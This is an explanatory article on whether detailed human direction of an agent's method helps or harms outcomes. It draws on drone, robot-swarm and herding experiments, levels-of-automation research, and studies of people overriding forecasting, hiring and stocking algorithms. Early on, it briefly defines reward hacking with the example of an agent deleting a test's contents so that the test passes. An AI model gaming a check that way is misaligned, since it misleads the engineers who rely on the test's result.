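# When detailed human direction of an agent's method makes outcomes worse

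## What is the difference between directing a goal and directing a method?

Directing a goal means telling a person or machine what a piece of work should achieve, while directing a method means telling them how to do it. A person in charge of a capable machine usually does some of both. Directing the method makes the machine's behaviour easier to predict and uses the overseer's own knowledge. It can also make the outcome worse, because the overseer's steps may be poorer than the ones the machine would have chosen, and specifying them takes time the overseer could have spent elsewhere.

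Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they built remotely controlled vehicles for the deep sea and for space. It has returned with agents built on language models, which can work for minutes or hours without a human. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications for a project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague high-level intent, which the researchers compare to a compass. They gave the AI rigid and exhaustive instructions, the "railway tracks" of the title, because they doubted that current systems could infer intent or set priorities. Nobody ran the specifications, so the study is evidence of how people direct machines but not of whether the direction helps.

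### Goals, constraints and methods

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. For example, an online shop might have automated tests, which are small programs that check whether its software works correctly. One test simulates a payment provider that responds too late to the first request, and checks that the software tries again and charges the customer only once. This test has started to fail, and an engineer gives the problem to an agent.

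A goal is the result the engineer wants and how the engineer will judge success. Here it might read: "Make the payment-timeout test pass, keep every other test passing, and make sure that a customer whose first request times out pays exactly once." The last clause guards against reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what it was meant to capture. For instance, an agent could make the test pass by deleting its contents.

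A constraint limits what the agent may do or use, but lets it choose among the methods still permitted. An example is "Do not edit the test files, and do not contact the live payment service."

A method is the steps, order, tools or ideas by which the agent pursues the goal. An engineer who wanted to direct that as well might write:

1. Open the checkout file and find the function that calls the payment provider.
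2. Raise the time limit on that call from five seconds to ten.
3. Run the payment test by itself.
4. If it still fails, add a second retry after the first.
5. Run the payment test again.
6. Submit the change for review.

Suppose the real fault is that the software gives its second request a new identification number, so the provider treats it as a second purchase. None of the six steps deals with the number, and step 4 could add a third charge. An agent given only the goal and the constraint is free to look anywhere for the fault, though it may not find it.

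It is less clear what an agent given the six steps should do when it notices the number. Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on unmanned military vehicles, gives one answer. It lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate, each with its own duty. The table applies them to the payment test.

| What the supervisor gives | For the payment test | What the subordinate owes |
|---|---|---|
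| A goal | The test passes and the customer pays once | Achieve it by any means available, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | The six steps | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Things to avoid | Do not edit the test files | Avoid them if possible, or report |
| Things to include | Use the shop's existing retry library | Include them if possible, or report |
| A policy | A small change is worth more than a quick one | Get the best result by those values |

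An agent given a plan has a duty to follow it "regardless of outcome". On that reading, it has done its job if it completes all six steps, even if the fix it submits does not work.

Some of these instructions could belong to more than one class. "Use the shop's existing retry library" limits the agent's resources, like a constraint, but it also specifies part of the method by picking a tool. Engineers could disagree about whether "Reproduce the failure before you change anything" is a step or a smaller goal. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a paper on robots for space, includes assumptions and suggestions among the things a supervisor communicates, along with goals, constraints, plans and orders. A suggestion such as "The time limit is probably too short" doesn't order anything, but it may steer an agent as firmly as a command would.

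Enough constraints can also leave an agent only one method. The bad example in *Give Agents Objectives With Boundaries*, a practitioner's note on delegating software work, is an order to edit line 42 of a checkout file, add a timeout, rerun one test and submit the change. The better version specifies the desired behaviour (one retry after a temporary provider timeout), requires that retries be safe to repeat, and requires test results as evidence. If an engineer gave the better version but forbade changes to any line except line 42, the agent would have almost as little choice of method as in the bad example.

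When it is unclear whether an instruction directs a goal or a method, it helps to ask how many choices it leaves to the agent. Directive oversight, which prescribes the method, comes in degrees because plans vary widely in how much they leave open. Miller's Playbook, a planning program for drone missions that borrows its idea from sports teams, lets an operator order "Airfield Denial". This is formally a plan, since it names an action and not a result, but the program can work out the rest once the operator has supplied a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. At the extreme, as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The same operator can instead go down level by level and fix the formation, altitude and waypoints.

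### Before, during and after the work

An overseer can direct the method at three moments, and the overseer knows different things at each.

A written procedure is method direction given before the work starts, in a prompt (the text a person gives a language model), an instruction file or a fixed workflow. The six steps are an example. Whoever writes them has to guess what the agent will run into. Licklider's 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* described how programmers of the time had to foresee every alternative, and how an unforeseen one halted the whole process. An agent that can improvise doesn't have to halt, since it can follow a step that no longer fits, depart from it, or ask what to do.

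An intervention is a command or correction that a human gives while the agent is working. For example, the engineer sees the agent reading the code that numbers payment requests and types, "Leave that and raise the time limit." Unlike someone who writes a procedure in advance, the engineer has seen some of the agent's work, but may still know less than the agent about what it has just found.

An override happens when a human replaces a decision that an algorithm has already made. For example, an engineer might replace an agent's finished fix with a different one, or a shop manager might change the quantity an ordering program chose. Both decisions are then on record, which helps researchers, but usually only the human's decision is carried out.

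The engineer can read a log of everything the agent does, insist on approving the change before it goes live, and keep the ability to stop the agent, all without prescribing any steps. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, arranges such rights in a series. At one end, the subordinate has full authority and need not report. Further along, it must inform the supervisor, or accept that the supervisor may step in, or wait for approval. Beyond that, it may only recommend, then only monitor and comment, and at the far end it has no authority.

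Approval becomes method direction if the engineer keeps rejecting sound fixes until a favourite one appears. People also often mistake check-ins for method direction. One participant in the experiment by Petridis and colleagues told the AI to report at least once a day and to explore as broadly as it saw fit. The researchers present the check-ins as part of the railway tracks, but requiring a daily report sets when the human hears from the agent and barely constrains how the agent works.

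### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the wider arrangement in which a person supervises a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions. The supervisor repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. When instructing or intervening, the supervisor can direct the computer's method, but can also simply change the goal. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

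The best-known way of describing how such systems divide the work is a ten-level scale of automation, which goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 7 it acts and then has to report, and at level 10 it acts without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also distinguished types of automation. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and each of these can be automated to a different level. For example, a system might collect and sort all the data by itself but leave the choice to a person.

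The ten-level scale mostly records what Miller calls the level of authority, and doesn't measure how detailed the human's instructions are. Miller treats that as a separate dimension, the level of abstraction, and illustrates it with a travel assistant. One assistant is told only "Get me to LAX on Monday". Another is told which booking site to use and why, that a non-stop flight would be good, and that the trip needs a car and a hotel. The first has more autonomy, whether or not someone has to approve the tickets. Another dimension covers resources, such as whether the assistant may spend $5,000 or only $100 without asking.

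How abstract an agent's instructions are and how much authority it has to act without approval can vary independently. An agent that runs the six payment steps overnight without anyone's approval has full authority but almost no choice of method, while another may be given only the goal and need permission for every edit. An experiment that compares "levels of automation" may change the approval rules, the detail of the instructions, or both, but only the change in detail is evidence about directive oversight.

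### Language-model agents

An AI agent is a system driven by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a test, the harness carries out the request and returns the result as new text. This cycle repeats until the work is finished or something stops it. Earlier systems often left less to the model. In prompt chaining, for example, a designer fixed the sequence of prompts in advance, as Petridis and colleagues recount.

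Standing instructions are often kept in a file beside the code. Symphony, an OpenAI system for running many coding agents, uses one called WORKFLOW.md. According to allthings.how, the top of the file can hold settings and the rest becomes the prompt for each task. Such a file can contain a goal, a list of prohibitions, a full procedure or a mixture, so its presence alone does not show that anyone has directed the agent's method.

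### What counts as a worse outcome

Most simply, an outcome is worse when the agent succeeds less often, for example by repairing fewer payment tests. It is also worse if the success rate stays the same but the work takes more time or money, including the time the engineer spends writing steps. Finally, a person who has to steer each agent can oversee fewer of them.

OpenAI built Symphony in response to that last problem. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes how each engineer used to open a few sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent, then repeatedly assign tasks, review the output and steer. Human attention became the bottleneck. Under Symphony, each task gets its own agent, which works to completion before a human reviews the result. IT Brief UK reports that the company also found its early workflow too rigid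 and began giving agents objectives instead of fixed transitions. Over the same period, it gave the agents more tools, letting them read review comments and inspect test logs, so the effect of the new instructions can't be separated from the effect of the new tools.

A procedure can improve one of these measures and worsen another. For example, a careful procedure might raise the success rate on each task but halve the number of agents one engineer can supervise.

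A negative finding about direction can mean that direction harms results, that it doesn't help, or that it takes more time or computing to get the same result. These claims differ in strength, but people often confuse them. Researchers can test them by comparison with a goal-only condition, in which the agent gets the goal and constraints but no method. Suppose each condition has 100 repairs, and the agent given only the goal succeeds at 80. If the agent given the six steps succeeds at 65, direction harms results. If it succeeds at 79, direction has no detectable benefit, but that doesn't show whether it took more time or computing. To show that direction takes more of either for the same result, a researcher needs good evidence that the success rates are close and a separate count of the extra hours or computing.

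A finding of "does not help" is especially weak when it comes from a small experiment. With 20 repairs per arm and a true success rate of 80% in both, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points on either side of the observed difference, so a researcher who saw no difference could not rule out a serious harm or a large benefit.

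*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an older experiment on a dynamic control task. People and the system performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone, which is evidence of harm. Letting the machine select the option reduced operators' workload and improved performance only slightly, so the result for human selection is closer to extra effort than to harm. Neither comparison had a person dictating steps to an agent, so the experiment bears on directive oversight only by analogy.

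## What did experiments with operators of robots and unmanned vehicles find?

Experiments with unmanned vehicles and robot swarms address the question more directly, because a person sends commands to machines that can already act by themselves. Researchers can run the same mission with and without the person, or vary how often the person sends commands. The experiments described here all took place in simulation, most with 20 to 40 participants. Their results differ on whether operators help, and much of the difference comes from what the operators could command and how well the machines did without them.

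### One operator and four vehicles

Engineers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences built a simulation called OPS-USERS around 2010. One operator supervises two surveillance drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Together the vehicles have to find moving targets, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones once the operator approves.

The vehicles divide the work by auction. Each one bids on a task according to how much it would add to the value of that vehicle's plan, and the highest bidder gets it. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second. The system is weaker at search, because the computing needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length. Each vehicle therefore looks only four waypoints ahead and can miss a promising area further away.

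The operator can add search tasks but doesn't steer the vehicles. If the search pattern looks poor, the operator can click on an area and set a priority and a time window for searching it, and the software works out which vehicle goes there and by what route. This intervention changes the vehicles' smaller goals but leaves most of the method to them. The operator must also approve each new schedule before the vehicles follow it. When the planner has a better schedule, a button turns green and a sound plays. The operator can then accept the schedule, try out changes to it, or keep the current one.

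The MIT researchers fixed these prompts at one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds and held back the plans the software could have offered in between. The 31 participants trained for about half an hour, then ran three ten-minute missions, one at each rate. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans gave themselves more work and kept the vehicles from performing at their best. Participants who had played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner and do better, while those with a negative attitude to drones tended to do worse.

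However, nobody told these operators to ignore the prompts. A participant who found the interface confusing might have ignored the prompts and also performed badly for other reasons, so the result doesn't establish that the extra replans caused the poor performance.

A later experiment gives better evidence about the rate of replanning, because the experimenters set the rate at the start of each mission. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could change how often the planner prompted them. Most did, but the starting rate still influenced the rates they later chose, and higher starting rates led to significantly lower system performance. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Maere, Clare and Cummings, reports that with more replanning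 the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A commander who cared mostly about destroying targets might therefore prefer more frequent replanning.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues examined whether operators add anything to the planner. They compared some participants from the first experiment with a perfectly obedient operator, one person who ran 27 missions, accepted every schedule (usually within half a second) and never added a search task. The obedient operator's results are in effect those of the planner working alone.

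The participants in this comparison changed about 30% of the planner's schedules. They found over 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompt rate, and up to 50% more at best. They also covered up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. The advantage in ground covered disappeared at 120 seconds, probably because the vehicles search when they have no other task and had more time to do so when schedules changed less often.

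Human help made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets neutralised. The planner already tracked targets between 79% and 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that people are good at judging where a target might be hiding and when to look there again, while tracking depends on fast, precise calculation.

The 50% figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants. The researchers kept those nine because they had followed the instruction to consider a new plan when prompted, and they had performed significantly better than everyone else. The paper doesn't compare the other 22 with the obedient operator, so it shows what a good operator can add but not what an average one would. If the nine found 50% more targets than the planner alone and the other 22 found 20% fewer, the average gain across all 31 would be close to zero.

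None of these operators dictated routes, so OPS-USERS provides little evidence about the most detailed kind of direction. It does suggest that a person can improve a planner's results by telling it where to look. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) found that letting operators change the planner's objective during the mission made no significant difference to system performance or workload among 30 participants.

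### Operators against an autonomous swarm

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that each respond to what is near them, without a central plan. In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) asked 32 participants, mostly students, to direct swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots, and compared their scores with a simple program's.

The task was a kind of foraging. People holding information appeared at random places on a map, and the information decayed while no robot was close enough to collect it. The robots therefore had to spread out to find people and then stay near them for a while. They also had to remain in radio contact with a base station, directly or through other robots, which limited their movement.

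Some participants used a method called selection, in which they drew a rectangle around a group of robots and chose a behaviour for them, such as stopping, moving to a point, spreading out or wandering at random. Others placed beacons on the map, and each beacon gave its behaviour to every robot that came within range. Both groups were directing the robots' method. No command told the robots to collect the information, so the operators had to turn that goal into movements themselves. In the autonomous runs, the robots wandered at random and stopped when they were close enough to someone to collect information.

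With 100 robots, the program averaged 847 across the five maps, while participants averaged 779 with selection and 627 with beacons. Most of the program's lead came from the one map without obstacles. On the other four maps, the program averaged 695, while participants averaged 719 with selection and 590 with beacons.

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, reports the same experiment more fully and adds a more basic benchmark, in which the robots wander at random for the whole mission. The researchers describe this as an operator who does nothing after the start. They also wrote several better programs for the task. The table gives the average share of the available information that each collected with 100 robots.

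| Map | Selection | Beacons | Idle operator | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| Cluttered | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 60.4% |
| Structured | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 42.1% |
| Cluttered and structured | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 61.2% |

On the first two maps, the average participant would have done better by leaving the robots alone. On the other three, participants' results did not differ significantly from the idle benchmark, so five minutes of commands had no detectable benefit. The result on the open map is direct evidence that intervention can do harm, because the robots, map and goal were the same with and without the operator's commands.

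One reason is the number of commands the task required. About 75 people appeared during a mission. To copy even the simple program with beacons, an operator would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes: placing a beacon at each person, switching it to a different behaviour once the robots had finished, and then removing it. Participants with beacons gave 39 instructions on average. Each instruction affected about 30 robots, compared with 10 for an instruction given by selection, and beacon users whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45). A single command probably moved many robots that were already in useful places.

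Participants who used selection tended to score higher if they gave more instructions, and with 200 robots the correlation between instructions and score reached 0.79, so fewer commands are not always better. Two experienced operators who had helped to design the system also tried it, and the one using selection came close to the program's score on the open map. Part of the apparent harm from human direction was therefore due to the operators' inexperience.

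Larger swarms made the operators' job harder. The researchers gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors and radios, so that every swarm had roughly the same total capability. The program's scores did not change significantly with swarm size, but participants' scores fell. According to the fitted trend lines, going from 50 robots to 200 lowered participants' scores by about 120 points with selection and about 220 with beacons. This is a problem for fan-out, the number of machines one person can oversee.

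The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because the researchers wrote most of them for this exact task with full knowledge of its rules. The researchers did not expect people to beat them. On a real search-and-rescue mission the task may change without warning, which is a large part of the case for having an operator. This objection applies less to the idle benchmark, which contained no special knowledge of foraging, although it did use the radio setting that restricted the robots' movement least.

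### When it pays to wait

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the idea of neglect benevolence, which means that a swarm of robots can do better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Researchers who study teams of robots often measure neglect tolerance instead, which is how long a robot can go without human attention before its performance drops. Researchers who use this measure assume that neglect eventually does harm.

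This happens because a swarm takes time to settle. In the simulation, the operator tells 40 robots to move in some direction, but each robot's heading is off by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours', until the group is moving the same way. A new command brings back the errors, and the averaging has to start again. An operator who keeps correcting the swarm's direction may prevent the robots from ever settling on a common heading.

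Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, and produced an algorithm for finding the best moment to give a command. Suppose the operator waits for a time w before sending a new goal, and let T(w) be the total time the system takes to reach that goal, including the wait. There is neglect benevolence if T(w) is smaller than T(0) for some w greater than zero.

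A system with one variable is enough to show how this can happen. Let x move towards its goal at a speed equal to the distance left, so dx/dt = goal − x. It starts at 0 with a goal of 10, but the operator now wants it to go to 6.

If the operator switches at once, x = 6(1 − e^(−t)) and the distance left is 6e^(−t). That distance falls to 0.1 when t = ln 60, or about 4.1 time units.

If the operator waits, x continues towards 10 along the curve x = 10(1 − e^(−t)). It reaches 6 when e^(−t) = 0.4, at t = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the operator switches at that moment, x is already at the new goal and stays there. Waiting cuts the total time from 4.1 units to 0.92.

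The old goal helps because it is further away, so it pulls x quickly through the region around 6, whereas a system aiming for 6 slows down as it approaches. If the operator waits longer than about 1.39 units (ln 4), x overshoots so far that coming back takes longer than switching immediately would have. If the new goal were 12, waiting would only waste time, because a goal of 12 pulls harder than a goal of 10 at every point on the way.

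The example also shows that neglect benevolence can occur even when the operator only sets goals. The operator chooses the right goal but can still lose time by sending it too early. The effect is likely to matter more when the operator directs the method, since detailed direction usually means more commands with less time between them.

The evidence from human operators is more mixed than the mathematical results. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues asked 21 participants to guide a swarm of 40 robots around an open area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so it was important to keep the swarm together. Each participant did the task under three conditions in random order, with no communication delay, with a ten-second delay in each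 direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made operators more patient. They gave fewer commands, and the swarm stayed significantly better connected, which the researchers take as support for neglect benevolence. But operators also found significantly fewer targets. The purpose of keeping the swarm connected was to find targets, so waiting did not improve the final result in this experiment.

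The delay slowed the operators down and also showed them old information, and the prediction display partly separates these two effects. With the display, operators gave about a third fewer commands than they did without any delay, and they did not find a significantly different number of targets. The extra commands they gave without the delay may therefore have been wasted effort, but with 21 participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

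People can apparently learn when to wait. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had operators change a robot swarm from one formation to another, and compared the timing of their commands with the calculated optimum. The operators learned to approximate the optimal timing, and did better when the display made it easy to see how far the robots had come towards agreement.

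### Limiting the operator's influence

If operators can disrupt a swarm, a designer might limit their control over it. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue for this on grounds of reliability in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*. A swarm can lose some of its robots and carry on, but an operator with full control becomes a single point of failure. Operators are still useful because they may know the mission's wider purpose, have information the robots can't sense, or notice conditions the designers didn't plan for. Crandall and colleagues therefore propose that a swarm should treat human input as one more piece of information to act on. They expect more human influence to reduce fault tolerance, though the curves they draw of this trade-off are hypothetical.

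Two years later, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, from the same university, tested the proposal in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). They simulated a swarm of robots modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The robots leave a central hub, find possible sites, and return to advertise them. Better sites attract more robots, until enough agree on one. The operator can place beacons that attract robots to part of the map.

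The researchers ran an early simulation of the danger they wanted to prevent. Traps surrounded the best site, and a simulated operator who was unaware of them kept calling robots towards it. When the operator used a weak beacon, which attracted only exploring robots that came near it, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. It lost at least 80% with a stronger beacon that also called robots out of the hub.

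They then wrote a limiter, a program that let only a few robots at a time answer a beacon until earlier ones had come back. It worked well with simulated operators, one of which kept favouring whichever site its initial information rated highest. When that information was wrong or incomplete and the operator could place up to eight beacons at a time, the swarm never chose the best site in 60 trials. With one beacon and the limiter, it chose the best site in 18 of 60.

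In the experiment with 36 human participants, the limiter did worst. Each participant used one type of control and completed three missions. The screen showed accurate information in one mission. In another, it left out some sites, and the best site was always one of them. In a third, it showed the wrong quality for most or all sites. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

| Operator's control | Accurate | Sites missing | Sites mislabelled | All |
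|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon and the limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

The pattern with human operators was nearly the opposite of the one with simulated operators, which had suggested that strong influence would be most dangerous when information was poor. Participants with eight beacons used about 20 a minute, compared with 5 for those with one beacon, and were more inclined to explore the map and check the information on their screens. When that information was already accurate, exploring and checking helped less, and constant beacons could stop the swarm from settling on a decision. With accurate information, the swarm ran out of time before reaching a decision in 4 of the 12 missions with eight beacons and in none of those with one.

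Twelve missions in each cell of the table are too few to support a firm ranking. The overall difference between the three types of control was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), although the dependence on information was (p = 0.02). Eight of the 36 comparisons between pairs of cells were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The gap between 11 and 6 in the first column is not among the eight. The results suggest that the right amount of influence depends on what the operator knows, but they don't show that any particular amount is best.

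Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of trials. All three groups did better, so human direction helped even with a limiter that the researchers judged a failure.

### Steering a robot or giving it commands

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, November 2026) reports an experiment that varies the detail of the instructions more directly. In a virtual-reality game, 24 participants had 90 seconds to get a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen. They could control only a helper robot, and the animals retreated from it as sheep do from a dog.

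Each participant steered the helper continuously with a joystick in one condition. In the other, they pressed a button for one of four commands (circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, or stop), and the helper worked out its own path. For "drive", the software drew the smallest convex polygon around the flock, found the point on the opposite side of the flock from the pen, and kept moving the helper to that point as the flock moved.

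Participants penned about 20 animals on average with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They also reported less mental and physical effort with the commands, with an average workload of 9.7 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.9 for the joystick. The researchers had expected commands to help most when the flock was loose and hard to keep together, but found no significant evidence of that.

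Of the swarm experiments, this is the closest to a fair test of detailed direction, because the goal, the flock and the helper stayed the same while the human's instructions became less detailed. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the researchers had programmed the four commands with a good herding technique and the position of the pen, whereas joystick users had to work out the technique and carry it out by hand. The gap of ten animals therefore reflects the researchers' knowledge of herding and the software's steadier control, as well as any harm from the detail of the human's direction.

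The experiment also had no goal-only condition, in which the helper would have herded the flock without further commands, so it can't show whether the participants' choices among the four commands added anything. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, which gave them more control, and 14 suggested combining it with the commands. One liked the commands but thought the helper sometimes circled too tightly, and wanted a button to adjust that.

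### How far the simulations generalise

Whether an operator helps or harms on average depends heavily on the environments researchers choose. Crandall and colleagues ran their honeybee swarm without an operator in ten environments. In one, 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In another, only 3.3% did, because traps and obstacles lay in the way and an adequate site was closer to the hub. An operator would have had little room to improve the first result or worsen the second. Ashcraft and colleagues chose environments that were difficult for the swarm but contained patterns a person could recognise, while Kolling and colleagues used an open map on which random wandering works well. This is part of the reason these last two experiments had opposite results, and neither shows how often real missions resemble either kind of environment.

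The participants were also beginners. Walker and colleagues trained theirs for ten minutes, and Kolling and colleagues gave theirs a single 25-minute practice mission. Professional operators would know much more about how the machines behave, and the results of the two experienced operators in the foraging task suggest that this knowledge could remove much of the harm. But even with practice, operators would not be comfortable performing 225 well-placed beacon actions in five minutes.

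The simulations left out most of what goes wrong with real robots. The MIT researchers assumed that their vehicles could not be destroyed, and the herding game took place on a flat field without obstacles, where the software always had the position of every animal. Sensor faults and hidden obstacles would make the automatic behaviour less reliable, which would strengthen the case for an operator, but they would also give the operator worse information. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

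The sizes of these effects are almost useless for predicting how human direction would affect AI agents. Without that direction, the machine followed a random walk in one experiment and used a search four waypoints deep in another, and a language-model agent works in neither way. Some of the mechanisms could still apply to AI agents. A person can interrupt a process that needed time to settle, may be unable to give commands as fast as the work requires, and may know something that the machine doesn't. But the operators in these experiments used buttons, beacons and joysticks, and none of the machines could warn the operator that an instruction was a bad idea.

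## What happens when people overrule an algorithm's decisions?

Planners, recruiters and shop buyers regularly overrule algorithms, and their employers often record what the algorithm recommended, what the person did instead and the result. Unlike the robot experiments, these records cover people doing their own jobs. In four field studies, people who overruled an algorithm tended to get worse results in hiring, stocking and warehouse packing, but planners improved sales forecasts at three of four companies.

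These studies of overrides are better evidence about when human judgement improves on a machine's than about what happens when people direct an agent's method. A planner who raises a forecast from 500 units to 550 changes one decision, but an engineer who tells an agent which file to open also affects what the agent does next.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Many companies forecast demand with software and then let planners adjust the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. They could check both the software's forecast and the planner's against actual sales.

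On average, adjustments slightly improved accuracy at all three manufacturers. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain at 3.6 percentage points in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, using figures from an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006).

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
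|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments helped everywhere. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, so a minority of very bad ones outweighed many modest improvements. In about a third of the upward adjustments, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, especially about promotions.

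They also estimate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the gain would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. The larger figure seems to average only the downward adjustments. Averaged over all 7,405 of the manufacturers' adjustments in the table, the gain is about 9 points.

Larger adjustments tended to help more than smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need nerve to make a large change, so they do it only with good reason, while they make many small changes just to show that they have looked at the forecast. But when the researchers simulated a ban on the smaller half of adjustments, accuracy didn't improve, partly because many of these moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. Small adjustments still took up time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time.

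The retailer's results were poor for a different reason, which is that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely level of sales. An adjustment that looks like an error in the table may therefore have been a sensible decision about stock, although the planners had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding. The retailer's software also forecast sales less accurately than simply repeating the previous week's figure. Some of the benefit of human adjustment therefore came from correcting a poor algorithm, and a better one would need less correction.

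### Overruled hiring tests and stocking decisions

Hiring decisions are harder to evaluate, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because half left within about 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training.

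Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. The researchers then examined 91,000 later hires by 445 managers, counting an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after the researchers controlled for location and the mix of applicants.

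That comparison doesn't prove that the exceptions caused the harm. Nobody assigned exception rates at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look the same as one who had passed them over.

A second comparison deals with part of this problem. The firms hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against choosing red applicants is therefore much stronger than the evidence against choosing yellow ones.

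The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return for shorter stays. They had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers.

A field experiment at a car-parts retailer gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha examined a tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. When merchants wanted to keep a product that the tool recommended removing, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

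Merchants' overrides lowered profits on products with mature or declining sales but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because a tool based on past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may know why demand is about to rise.

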